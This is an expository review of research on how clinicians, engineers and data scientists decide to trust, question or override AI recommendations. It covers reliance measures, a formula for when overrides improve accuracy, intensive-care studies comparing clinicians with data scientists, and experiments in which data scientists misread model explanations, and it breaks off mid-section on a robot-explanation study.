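# How domain experts and data specialists decide when to trust, question or override AI recommendations

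## What it means to trust, question or override an AI recommendation

An AI recommendation is a computer model's output, usually a prediction, a classification or a proposed action, that a person sees before making a decision. Hospitals, courts, regulators and factories often use such systems with what researchers call a human in the loop, someone who sees the recommendation, has the authority to depart from it, and is responsible for the final decision. This person is expected to catch the model's mistakes without rejecting too much of its good advice.

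People bring different knowledge to the decision to trust, question or override an AI recommendation. Suppose a water company uses a model that estimates, from vibration and temperature readings, which pumps will fail within a month, and the model flags pump 14 for replacement. The maintenance engineer, a *domain expert* trained in the field where the decision is made, knows that a contractor has just bolted a compressor to the same floor and that the floor now shakes. A data scientist at the company, a *data specialist* trained in data and models, has never seen the pump. She checks how often pumps with this score went on to fail, and whether this month's readings still resemble the ones used to train the model. Both have reason to doubt the flag, but the engineer's reason is specific to this pump, while the data scientist's applies to any pump with similar readings. One person can belong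 to both groups, such as an engineer who learned to program and built the model herself.

### The terms

*Trust* is a person's belief that an AI system is reliable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is whether the person's final decision follows the system's recommendation. An *override* is a final decision that departs from the recommendation after the person has seen it. If the engineer reads the flag and leaves pump 14 in place, she has overridden it, whatever she thinks of the model in general. She may also question the flag first, by putting a portable sensor on the pump or asking the data scientist for the score's track record, and then follow or override it. Experiments mostly record final answers, so researchers can't tell from their data whether a person who agreed had questioned the recommendation or accepted it without thought.

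*Appropriate reliance* means following AI advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Over-reliance* (automation bias) is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* (algorithm aversion) is rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a high rate of agreement with the AI is weak evidence of appropriate reliance, because someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well without judging any cases.

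*Complementarity* means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, but *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for any result that beats the AI alone, which is an easier standard whenever the human is the stronger of the two. An *explanation* is information given with a recommendation about why the model made it, such as a heatmap or a list of weighted factors.

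### Stated trust and actual behaviour

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a questionnaire about trust could stand in for measuring behaviour. The study recruited 300 people online, of whom 298 finished. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. Each looked at the records of 15 students, saw an AI prediction of whether each student would graduate or drop out, and made the final decision. The simulated AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%), close to the accuracy people had achieved unaided in a pilot. Afterwards, participants filled in a standard trust questionnaire.

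Stated trust and the rate of agreement with the AI had a correlation of 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35), so differences in stated trust account for about 6% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Some participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Among them, stated trust also had a correlation of 0.25 with how often they switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. The two behavioural measures, agreement and switching, were much more strongly correlated with each other, at 0.70.

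Trust and reliance should be only loosely linked because, as Schoeffer and colleagues argue, trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision. An engineer with one afternoon to check forty flagged pumps may follow a model she distrusts, or she may trust the model but overrule it on the pump she knows best.

Another result from Spillner and colleagues roughly parallels the comparison between domain experts and data specialists. Participants who rated their own knowledge of university life higher reported more trust in the AI but did not rely on it any differently. Prior experience with AI made no difference to trust or reliance. But the participants were members of the public rating themselves, and using a chatbot is very different from training a model. The stakes were also imaginary. The study does establish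 that a survey in which experts say they trust or distrust a system is weak evidence of what they will do with it.

### When overriding helps

For a decision with two possible answers, a short calculation gives the conditions under which a person's overrides improve on the AI. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. Let *f* be the rate at which the expert overrides right advice, and *c* the rate at which the expert overrides wrong advice. The final decision is correct in two situations: the AI was right and the expert left it alone, or the AI was wrong and the expert stepped in. So

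final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Without the expert, accuracy would be *a*. The expert therefore helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *af*, which rearranges to

*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The left side of the inequality is the expert's power of discrimination, meaning how many times more likely she is to override wrong advice than right advice. The right side is the odds that the AI is correct. The inequality holds exactly when more than half of all overrides land on wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues reach the same result by counting cases. Final accuracy minus the AI's accuracy equals the share of cases with a correct override minus the share with a wrong one.

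The table works this through for 1,000 cases and an expert who catches half of the AI's errors (*c* = 0.50).

| AI accuracy (*a*) | Right advice overridden (*f*) | *c*/*f* | Needed: *a*/(1 − *a*) | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 10 | 2.3 | 150 | 35 | 0.815 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 10 | 9 | 50 | 45 | 0.905 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 5 | 9 | 50 | 90 | 0.860 |
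| 0.98 | 0.05 | 10 | 49 | 10 | 49 | 0.941 |

The expert with *f* = 0.05 is equally skilled in all three of her rows. She raises the weak model's accuracy by more than eleven points and the good model's by half a point, but lowers the strong model's by almost four. The strong model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and she still rejects one in twenty of the 980 that are right. To break even with that model while still catching half its errors, she could override only about one in a hundred right recommendations.

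Overriding an AI at random lowers expected accuracy if the AI does better than a coin toss. Random overrides make *c* and *f* equal, so their ratio is 1, while the AI's odds of being right are above 1. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* (Schoeffer et al.) shows that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong will therefore raise their expected accuracy by agreeing more often, with no gain in judgement. An intervention that makes people more accurate may only have made them agree with the AI more often.

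How often people agree with an AI does not determine how accurate their final decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. If they override only wrong advice, final accuracy is 100%. If they override only right advice, it is 33.3%. In the student-support experiment, participants followed a 73%-accurate AI in 73% of cases, and their final accuracy was also 73%, the same as the AI's alone. These averages imply that they overrode roughly half of the wrong advice and about 18% of the right advice. Because right advice was about 2.7 times as common as wrong advice, the overrides introduced about as many errors as they corrected.

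The formula compares the result only with the AI working alone, so an expert who raises the score from the model's 0.90 to 0.905 has not achieved complementarity if she would have scored 0.92 by herself. It covers only choices between two options; with more, a person can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one. It also treats *c* and *f* as fixed, although Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people come to rely too much on highly reliable automation and too little on poor automation.

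A plain count also treats every error as equally bad, which is often wrong. If correcting one AI error matters *w* times as much as spoiling one right answer, the threshold falls to *a*/(1 − *a*) divided by *w*. The expert who lowers the 98%-accurate model's accuracy would still improve the overall result once *w* exceeds about 5, which is plausible when the rare error is a missed cancer or a collapsed bridge.

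### What the two common experiments can measure

Researchers estimate these quantities with two main designs. In the first, called the advice-first, one-step or concurrent design, the person sees the case and the AI's advice together and gives one answer. Researchers can then measure final accuracy and both override rates. The design resembles much real work, where people don't usually record their own opinion before opening the software. However, researchers cannot tell whether someone who agreed with the AI was persuaded by it or would have given the same answer anyway.

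The own-answer-first design, also called two-step or sequential, has the person commit to an answer, then see the advice, then answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter when one side is right and the other wrong:

| First answer | AI advice | Person keeps first answer | Person switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
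| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Researchers compute the share of good outcomes in each row, and a person with perfect discrimination would score 1 on both. Over-reliance has a narrower meaning in this table than in ordinary use, because it excludes cases in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI without its advice. A study that shows people the advice first would count those cases as over-reliance, so rates from the two designs are not interchangeable.

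*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) shows why it helps to record people's answers before they see an AI's advice. The researchers gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles, took a first answer, then showed advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Between first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels matched the truth (high on right advice, low on wrong) and by 2 points when they were reversed. With reversed labels, people who started out wrong kept their wrong answer far more often than they switched to the AI's right one, so the larger problem was that people didn't use good advice labelled low confidence. A study that collected only final answers would have recorded the lost accuracy, but it couldn't have separated people who kept their own wrong answer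 from people who switched to the AI's wrong one. Adding more steps can isolate other influences. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that shows the prediction and then its explanation in separate stages, so that any change after the explanation can be attributed to it.

The drawback is that asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may change the behaviour under study, because they can anchor on what they have already said. Some researchers have hoped that this anchoring would reduce over-reliance, and Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it did. In their own study, which randomly assigned people to one design or the other, those who answered first accepted wrong advice more often. Whether answering first raises or lowers over-reliance seems to depend on the task, and a rate measured in one workflow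 does not reliably predict the rate in the other.

Even switching after a disagreement is an incomplete measure, since a person may switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Under what influence*, using four medical studies covering 330 clinicians. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied considerably between studies.

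### The average result so far

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the usual baseline for this field. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Adding explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

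The average combines two opposite results, which fit the override condition. The combination beat both people and the AI alone when people were the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. They cite an experiment that used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four fewer correct answers per hundred than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, 17 more per hundred than the AI alone. The participants knew more about the birds than about the reviews, so this comparison is the best argument in these data for having a domain expert work with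 the AI.

That argument needs care because the 106 experiments mix doctors with students and online crowdworkers, and their results vary enormously. Most are laboratory tasks with a fixed set of options. The benefit of people working with AI over people working alone may also be inflated, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies reporting such a benefit were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI.

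Another objection is that the participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. The average effect was positive in those conditions (*g* = 0.12) and negative in the rest (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also gave explanations, with an effect of 0.30 with feedback, from only 24 results, and −0.31 without it. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so this remains a correlation. Feedback could plausibly help, since a person who never learns when the AI was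 wrong has little basis for raising *c* or lowering *f*. An engineer who sees which pumps fail gets that information as part of the job, but many other experts get it late or never.

Newer models have not removed the shortfall. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analysed 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their exact size. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did.

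Neither average separates trained professionals from other people. The experiments that measure appropriate reliance directly provide little evidence about professionals either, because 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

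## Clinicians and data scientists on the use of AI in intensive care

Intensive care is an obvious place to try AI because it produces more patient data than its overworked staff can follow. In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) asked 19 data scientists and 61 intensive-care clinicians (25 doctors and 36 nurses) how people and AI should share the work. The study measured opinions, and no participant received an AI recommendation to follow or override.

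Bienefeld watched clinicians at work for 30 morning shifts of eight and a half hours each to decide what to ask about. The researchers used her notes and hospital documents to identify six core tasks: monitoring patient data, documenting care, analysing medical data such as images and test results, prescribing, diagnosing, and interacting with patients.

The data scientists worked at universities or for makers of medical technology, and had between 8 and 21 years' experience. They took part in a Delphi survey, a method in which experts answer the same questions anonymously several times. After each round the researchers sent everyone the group's answers and reasons, and each expert could then change their mind. The survey ended after three rounds, when agreement on every task had passed 70%. For each task, the experts chose the level of sharing that they thought the technology could support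 safely and effectively:

- **Level 1:** AI cannot significantly improve on what people do.
- **Level 2:** AI helps, but the task always needs a person.
- **Level 3:** AI could do the task alone, but human input makes the result more reliable.
- **Level 4:** AI does the task reliably without human input, and people step in only when something goes wrong.

A clinician who sees each recommendation and can override it is working at level 2 or 3. At level 4, nobody checks every output. The experts also answered a separate question about whether hospitals should use AI for this task at all, given the social and ethical consequences.

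The researchers interviewed the clinicians, who did not fill in this survey, for 60 to 90 minutes each about how they would like to work with AI and who should have control and responsibility. They then sorted the clinicians' answers into themes.

| Task | Level chosen by data scientists | Agreement on that level, round 1 to round 3 | Data scientists who said hospitals should use AI | Clinicians' view |
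|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 63.6% to 72.7% | 92% | Automate it, if staff no longer have to watch the AI |
| Documenting care | 3 | 90.1% throughout | 100% | Automate it and let staff check for errors |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 81.8% to 100% | 92% | Useful, if clinicians decide whether to follow the advice |
| Prescribing | 2 | 81.8% to 90.1% | 92% | Useful, but AI must never start a treatment itself |
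| Diagnosing | 2 | 81.8% to 90.1% | 53% | Useful, if clinicians keep the final decision |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90.1% throughout | 0% | Leave it to people |

### Where the two groups agreed

Both groups were glad to hand over routine work to AI. The data scientists thought people cope badly with long streams of heart-rate and blood-pressure readings, and one compared the problem to weather forecasting. Clinicians also wanted automatic monitoring, but only if they didn't have to supervise it. One nurse complained that AI had so far doubled the work, because staff still had to do the monitoring themselves. A data scientist was more relaxed about failures, reasoning that patients would not die if the system sometimes failed. Another nurse, speaking about a different task, described intensive-care patients as always on the border between life and death.

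Both groups wanted a person to approve every prescribed treatment. One data scientist wanted this because software is not legally liable for a decision. A junior doctor welcomed warnings about drug interactions, where people make more mistakes than machines, but thought it too dangerous for a system to start a therapy. Both groups also rejected using AI to interact with patients, even if it became technically possible, because they thought this work depends on human empathy.

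Bienefeld and colleagues count data scientists and clinicians as agreeing on the AI's role in analysing medical data, but the two groups' answers match only loosely. The data scientists chose level 3, at which the AI could do the task alone. Clinicians wanted to stay "in the driver's seat" and decide each time whether to follow the AI's advice, which sounds more like level 2. Their answers contain no level ratings that would settle the question.

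The researchers used both sets of answers to build a decision rule for hospitals. If a system is almost perfectly reliable and raises no ethical concerns, they recommend level 4. If it is less reliable, they recommend level 2 or 3, provided that clinicians can interpret its results or someone else is responsible for the outcome. If a system is neither reliable nor interpretable and clinicians are still responsible for the outcome, they recommend that the hospital stay at level 1 or not use the system. The rule is sensible about overrides, because a hospital gains little from a clinician's authority to reject advice if the clinician cannot judge it.

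### The disagreement about diagnosis

The data scientists were divided over using AI for diagnosis. By the third round, 90.1% of them agreed that it could help as long as a person always took part, but 47% said that hospitals should not use it for diagnosis. All the clinicians accepted this use as long as they kept the final decision.

Some of the data scientists objected that their own field had not yet solved problems of bias, transparency and equity, and should therefore stay out of such consequential decisions. Others worried about the effect on doctors. One argued that diagnosis is the core of medicine, and that an AI that did it would take away people's reason for becoming doctors.

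Clinicians raised neither point when they discussed diagnosis. A senior doctor said that the benefit to patients mattered most, and that AI could help with rare diseases and with doctors' cognitive biases. The clinicians mainly feared standardised treatment. One nurse pointed out that one patient can feel fine with a blood pressure of 60 while another collapses.

The nurse's worry overlaps with the data scientists' worry about bias, because a model that works well on average can fail for patients who differ from those in its training data. A data scientist would look for this by comparing error rates between groups of patients, while a nurse encounters it when a recommendation doesn't fit a particular patient. The concerns still differ, because a model with equal error rates for every group can be wrong about an individual.

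The wording of the question may also explain part of the split. The data scientist who objected on grounds of bias would still have allowed a "recommendation engine" that doctors never fully relied on, which is close to what the clinicians accepted. The same expert thought that prescribing would not always need human oversight, so the objection did not apply to AI in all serious decisions.

The groups also differed in what they wanted to know about a system. Data scientists would share work with a system only if it was transparent and predictable and they could influence it. Clinicians said they would not need to understand the algorithm if they could interpret its results, just as people drive cars without knowing how the engine works.

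### How much weight the comparison can bear

Some of the contrast between the two groups may come from how the researchers questioned them. They asked the data scientists directly whether AI should be used, told them to consider ethics, and showed them their colleagues' reasons. The clinicians talked more freely about control, responsibility and the future, so their silence about bias is weak evidence that they don't care about it. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), radiologists named bias in data or training as a major concern, although only 45% of trainees did. But radiologists may know more about AI than intensive-care staff do, since much of medical AI is used to read images.

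The finding that clinicians weren't worried about their status should be treated with similar caution. The data scientists answered anonymously, while the clinicians spoke to an interviewer, and a doctor may not want to admit to fearing a loss of prestige. Nurses, who have less to lose if AI takes over diagnosis, made up 59% of the clinicians. One nurse did worry about their own role, but for the sake of patient care, saying it would be "incredibly hard" if nursing became a matter of operating the AI.

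The percentages are also difficult to reconcile with a panel of 19. Bienefeld and colleagues report that nobody dropped out, yet 63.6%, 72.7% and 81.8% correspond to seven, eight and nine people out of eleven. They also describe two experts as 18.2% of the panel, but two out of 19 would be 10.5%. The repeated 90.1% is presumably an error for 90.9%, or ten out of eleven. On whether hospitals should automate monitoring, they give "all but one" expert as 92%, which fits a group of 12 or 13. The split on diagnosis fits a ten-to-nine vote among 19 people, but it would also fit a group of 15 or 17. The quotations come from 13 different data scientists, so more than eleven people must have answered.

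These differences matter most where the vote was close. If eleven people chose the levels, a net change of one vote moved monitoring past the 70% threshold between the second and third rounds. The researchers acknowledge that the Delphi method can also pressure people who disagree to conform. On diagnosis, one changed vote among 19 would have produced a majority against AI. The 47% who objected were a substantial part of this hand-picked panel, but the figure can't be used to estimate the share among data scientists in general.

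### Developers and clinicians working on one system

The same research group had earlier studied clinicians and developers looking at the same screen. *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023) followed the design of a prediction system in a 12-bed neurological intensive care unit in Zurich for about a year. The system estimated whether patients who had bled from a burst brain aneurysm would develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a dangerous shortage of blood supply to the brain, within the next 48 hours.

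The study's total of 112 developers and clinicians combines 95 clinicians who answered a survey, six people in a focus group and 11 interviews, so anyone who took part twice may be counted twice. Only four participants were developers: a data scientist, two software engineers and a product designer. The study is therefore much better evidence about clinicians than about data specialists.

The prototype displayed a risk score between 0 and 1, along with Shapley values, which show how much each of the model's inputs raised or lowered the score. The developers included the Shapley values because they believed clinicians had to understand what the model was doing. Clinicians had agreed at the start that explanations were important, and their average intention to use the system was 6.37 out of 7. But when they tried the prototype, they found the Shapley values unhelpful.

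One senior doctor, looking at a risk score of 0.8, wanted to know whether it made sense clinically. The doctor wanted to know what the team had done on the day the risk was high, whether they had ordered a scan, and whether the patient developed the condition. Another question was whether the risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure inside the skull. Bienefeld and colleagues call this a search for *clinical plausibility* and contrast it with the developers' aim of *model interpretability*, which is needed to assess reliability and remove bias.

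The groups also disagreed about which evidence to believe. Developers tended to treat the data as the most reliable source, whereas clinicians treated the prediction as one piece of information among several and wanted to examine the patient. A senior doctor said that the system can't detect that a patient can no longer move an arm. Developers hoped that the model would discover unknown patterns, but clinicians trusted it when its explanations matched published research. A junior doctor accepted that standard severity scales contributed to the prediction but suspected that the contribution of white blood cells was a random correlation. Another doctor had the same doubt about creatinine, a substance measured in blood tests, but then wondered whether the model had found something new.

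### Checking the model and checking the case

Data specialists are trained to check a model's track record and training data, while clinicians are trained to check whether its output fits the particular patient. Each group can also do some of the other's checking.

Whether overrides help depends on both the model's accuracy and the clinician's judgment of each case. The model's accuracy determines how selective her overrides must be, but it doesn't show which individual alerts are wrong. She has to judge that from the case, and how well she does so determines her power of discrimination, *c*/*f*.

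A plausible explanation cannot replace a check of the model. The Zurich model's developers trained and tested it on 143 patients and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.747. Given one patient who went on to develop the condition and one who did not, the model would score the first higher about three times in four. A Shapley chart does not contain this information, because it accounts for the score whether the score is right or wrong. Different explanation methods can also give different reasons for the same prediction, a problem that *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* examined with critical-care clinicians in Australia. A clinician might find one of those reasons plausible and another absurd.

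Checking the case works best when the clinician has information that the model lacks, such as the paralysed arm. It is riskier when she rejects a recommendation only because it conflicts with what she already believes. Suppose an alert system is right 80% of the time, and a doctor overrides half of its wrong advice and a tenth of its right advice. Final accuracy rises to 82%. If she also starts rejecting advice because its reasons are unfamiliar, and so overrides 15% of the right advice without catching any more errors, accuracy falls to 78%. Bienefeld and colleagues recognise this risk of confirmation bias. They cite a hospital system where clinicians trusted early sepsis warnings only once symptoms appeared, so the warnings had to be delayed until then, which removed much of their value.

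Clinicians may also ask questions that a model cannot answer. The doctor who wondered about mannitol wanted to know what treatment would do, but the Zurich model had learned only which measurements tended to accompany the condition. If staff entered a lower creatinine value, the score might fall, yet lowering the patient's creatinine would not necessarily reduce the real risk. A data specialist would recognise that the model had learned correlations rather than causes, and the developers were therefore wary of offering a feature that let staff try out different values.

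Dutch clinicians described doing something similar in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026). One would enter an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the predicted response to treatment changed. Age is a crude measure of fitness, but the model's prediction for a 70-year-old reflects the 70-year-olds in its training data, and nobody has established that a fit 80-year-old resembles them.

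### Newer studies of both groups

The contrast between model and case has reappeared elsewhere, with some important exceptions. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025), developers of a system that predicts cerebral palsy left out explanations to find out what clinicians would ask. They expected requests for technical accounts of the model, but the clinicians wanted to compare its output with their own assessment. One was pleased when graphs let her compare what she saw with what the model had detected. Wanting this comparison was reasonable, because she would have to answer for the decision. However, agreement between a clinician and a model is only modest evidence that both are right, because they can make the same mistake.

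A Dutch project on suicide risk shows why a hospital needs both clinical and data expertise. Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, studied a team led by two data scientists at a mental health institution. Clinicians considered the standard suicide-prevention questionnaire the most promising source of predictors, but the data scientists found a recent one for only 21.95% of cases. The clinicians suggested that staff probably completed it mainly when they already suspected a risk. A model built on those questionnaires would have over-represented patients whom staff were already worried about and might have performed badly for other patients.

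The data scientists noticed missing data, and the clinicians could explain what the gaps probably meant. The two groups also disagreed about the finished model. The data scientists had prioritized predictive performance and built a model too complex to interpret directly, while clinicians wanted to know why a patient's risk was high so they could plan treatment. Hummel and colleagues learned the clinicians' views mostly through the development team, and the algorithm had not entered clinical use.

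Clinicians sometimes want details about the model itself. For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. They later reanalysed the same interviews for the study that reported the age experiment. The clinicians wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients the data covered and whom the developers had excluded, so that they could judge whether their patient belonged to the population on which the developers had trained the model. Clinicians have little use for the model's internal workings, but they need to know its limits in order to check a case.

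The two groups agreed less about who should enforce those limits. Some AI experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside the intended population. Clinicians were divided, and some thought the decision belonged to them. This is also a disagreement about overrides, because a doctor who uses a model outside its limits is overriding its developers. These interviews covered AI in general, and only three of the eight experts worked on AI for medical imaging. The others managed innovation or data infrastructure.

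Clinicians' trust also depends on how ill the patient is. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, at one American health system. Three-quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, but only 44% said they would for critically ill patients in intensive care. The survey gave clinicians no figures for the AI's accuracy in either group of patients, so it can't show whether the lower trust was justified. It also included no data scientists and did not measure clinicians' actual decisions.

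Of these studies, one from cardiology comes closest to examining actual overrides. In *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 clinicians and five staff of the company behind EchoGo Pro, an AI system that reads ultrasound scans of the heart under stress. The company's staff believed the system could detect changes that clinicians could not. The clinicians, who had used it in trials at two English hospitals, regarded their own readings as the gold standard and followed them whenever the AI disagreed. They pointed out that they also knew the patient's history and had watched the patient during the test. They also asked whether the developers had trained the model on images as poor as those clinicians saw every day.

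The clinicians recalled patients whom the AI had reported as normal or low risk but in whom further tests found serious disease. They could recall no case in which they had called a scan normal and the AI had correctly called it abnormal. This may be weaker support for their overrides than it seems, because patients the clinicians considered ill went on to further tests, which could prove the AI wrong. When they considered a patient healthy and dismissed the AI's warning, there may have been no further test to prove them wrong. To find out how often such overrides are right, researchers would have to establish the correct diagnosis for every patient, whatever the clinician decided.

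## How data scientists judge model explanations and AI-written analyses

The intensive-care clinicians were content to leave a model's inner workings to others, provided they could interpret its results. In practice, that work falls to data specialists, who have to judge whether the data were sound, what the model learned from them, and whether its reported accuracy means anything. Approving a faulty model can do more damage than following one wrong recommendation, because the model's errors affect everyone who uses it.

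Technical training does not always keep people from trusting a model too much. In two studies from before AI agents were common and two from 2026, training helped some people find serious faults, but many trained people missed them, especially when a chart or a finished-looking analysis gave them no obvious reason to question it.

### Charts of what a model has learned

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use explanation tools to find faults in a dataset. They interviewed six data scientists about problems they faced at work, then built those problems into a test for 11 others at a large technology company. The test used 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

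Six of the 11 used a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a data scientist can plot the effect of age, for example, as a single curve. The other five used SHAP, a software package that computes Shapley values, which the Zurich developers had also shown to doctors. The models in both groups were right about 90% of the time. The researchers gave everyone a printed tutorial, let them explore the data, and asked questions that should have led them to each problem. They counted a problem as found if the person expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, or wanted more testing.

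| Problem | What the researchers did | Found it (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Entered the average age, 38, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Split federal employees between three labels with the same meaning | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four broad bands | 3 |
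| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model by looking at 20 of its errors | 8 |

Participants did well on the last two problems, which the researchers asked about almost directly. The other four were hidden in the data, and participants detected them only 11 times out of a possible 44. They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

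The fault in the age column shows how a data scientist can read a chart correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose that 25 people in a dataset really are 38 and that 8 of them, or 32%, are high earners. If someone then enters 38 for another 24 high earners whose ages are missing, the share of high earners at that age rises to 32 out of 49, or 65%. A model trained on these data learns that 38-year-olds are unusually likely to be high earners, and the age chart spikes at 38.

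One participant saw the spike, admitted not knowing why it was there, and decided it made sense. Another compared average ages, found the result agreed with SHAP, declared "All's good!" and gave the highest confidence rating. But that comparison used the same altered data as the model, so it repeated the error. To find the fault, the participant would have had to ask why so many people had the same age.

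The chart accurately showed that the model had learned to treat 38 as a sign of high income, and was misleading only as evidence about people. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), which examines how researchers use such tools in published papers, defines it as misuse to take a SHAP value, which describes how an input affects the model's prediction, as evidence about the real outcome.

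Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another didn't fully understand SHAP values but assumed the developers had shown them for a reason. Two participants largely gave up on the tools. One of them couldn't work out how SHAP calculated its scores and began to doubt every answer given so far. This was a reasonable response to a chart the participant couldn't read, but it also meant missing whatever the chart could have shown.

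Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Some saw the real explanations, and others saw scrambled ones, in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. People who saw the scrambled explanations had less confidence in the model, so they were paying some attention to the content. But they found these explanations just as reasonable as the other group found the real ones, and they were no more likely to voice suspicion or call the model unready for use.

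Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants thought the model was ready, while 18.3% rated its readiness low and 14.2% were neutral. Many relied on intuition or on the accuracy figures. One participant, who was shown a scrambled SHAP chart, made up a story about a white, married, college-educated person in full-time private work and concluded that the high income made "actual sense". The story's plausibility was a problem because the scrambled chart no longer reflected how the model worked.

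People who used the GAM read its charts more accurately than people who used SHAP, and with less mental effort. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to favour deployment on the basis of scrambled explanations. Similarly, *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports an experiment in which people with more years in machine learning and data science interpreted SHAP explanations better. SHAP users who felt confident also tended to be right, but about three-quarters of all participants in the experiment said that the explanations didn't tell them enough to predict what the model would do with a new example.

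These are correlations, and people who stay in data science for many years may differ from beginners in other ways. The survey also measured opinions about deployment rather than decisions to deploy a real model to customers. Participants had to rely on printed results because they couldn't run their own tests on the data. Kaur and colleagues studied only people with machine-learning experience, so they could not establish whether data scientists read such charts better or worse than other people.

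### Faith in numbers, with and without AI training

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without training in AI. A first version appeared in 2021 as *The Who in Explainable AI*. The trained group was 96 undergraduates on an AI course who had passed a knowledge test. The untrained group was 83 online crowdworkers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone was 25 or younger, and the groups had similar levels of education.

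Participants imagined that they were space explorers trapped in a dome on another planet. They watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All three robots made the same moves with the same results, but they gave different commentaries. One explained in English why it was making each move. Another only announced the move, for example "I will move right". The third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers.

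The researchers did not tell participants what the numbers meant or how the robot used them. The numbers were Q-values, a robot's estimates of how much reward it will eventually collect if it takes each available action now. The robot takes the action with the highest value. Someone who knows which number belongs to which action can therefore see what the robot will do and how close the alternatives were, but not why one action is better than another.

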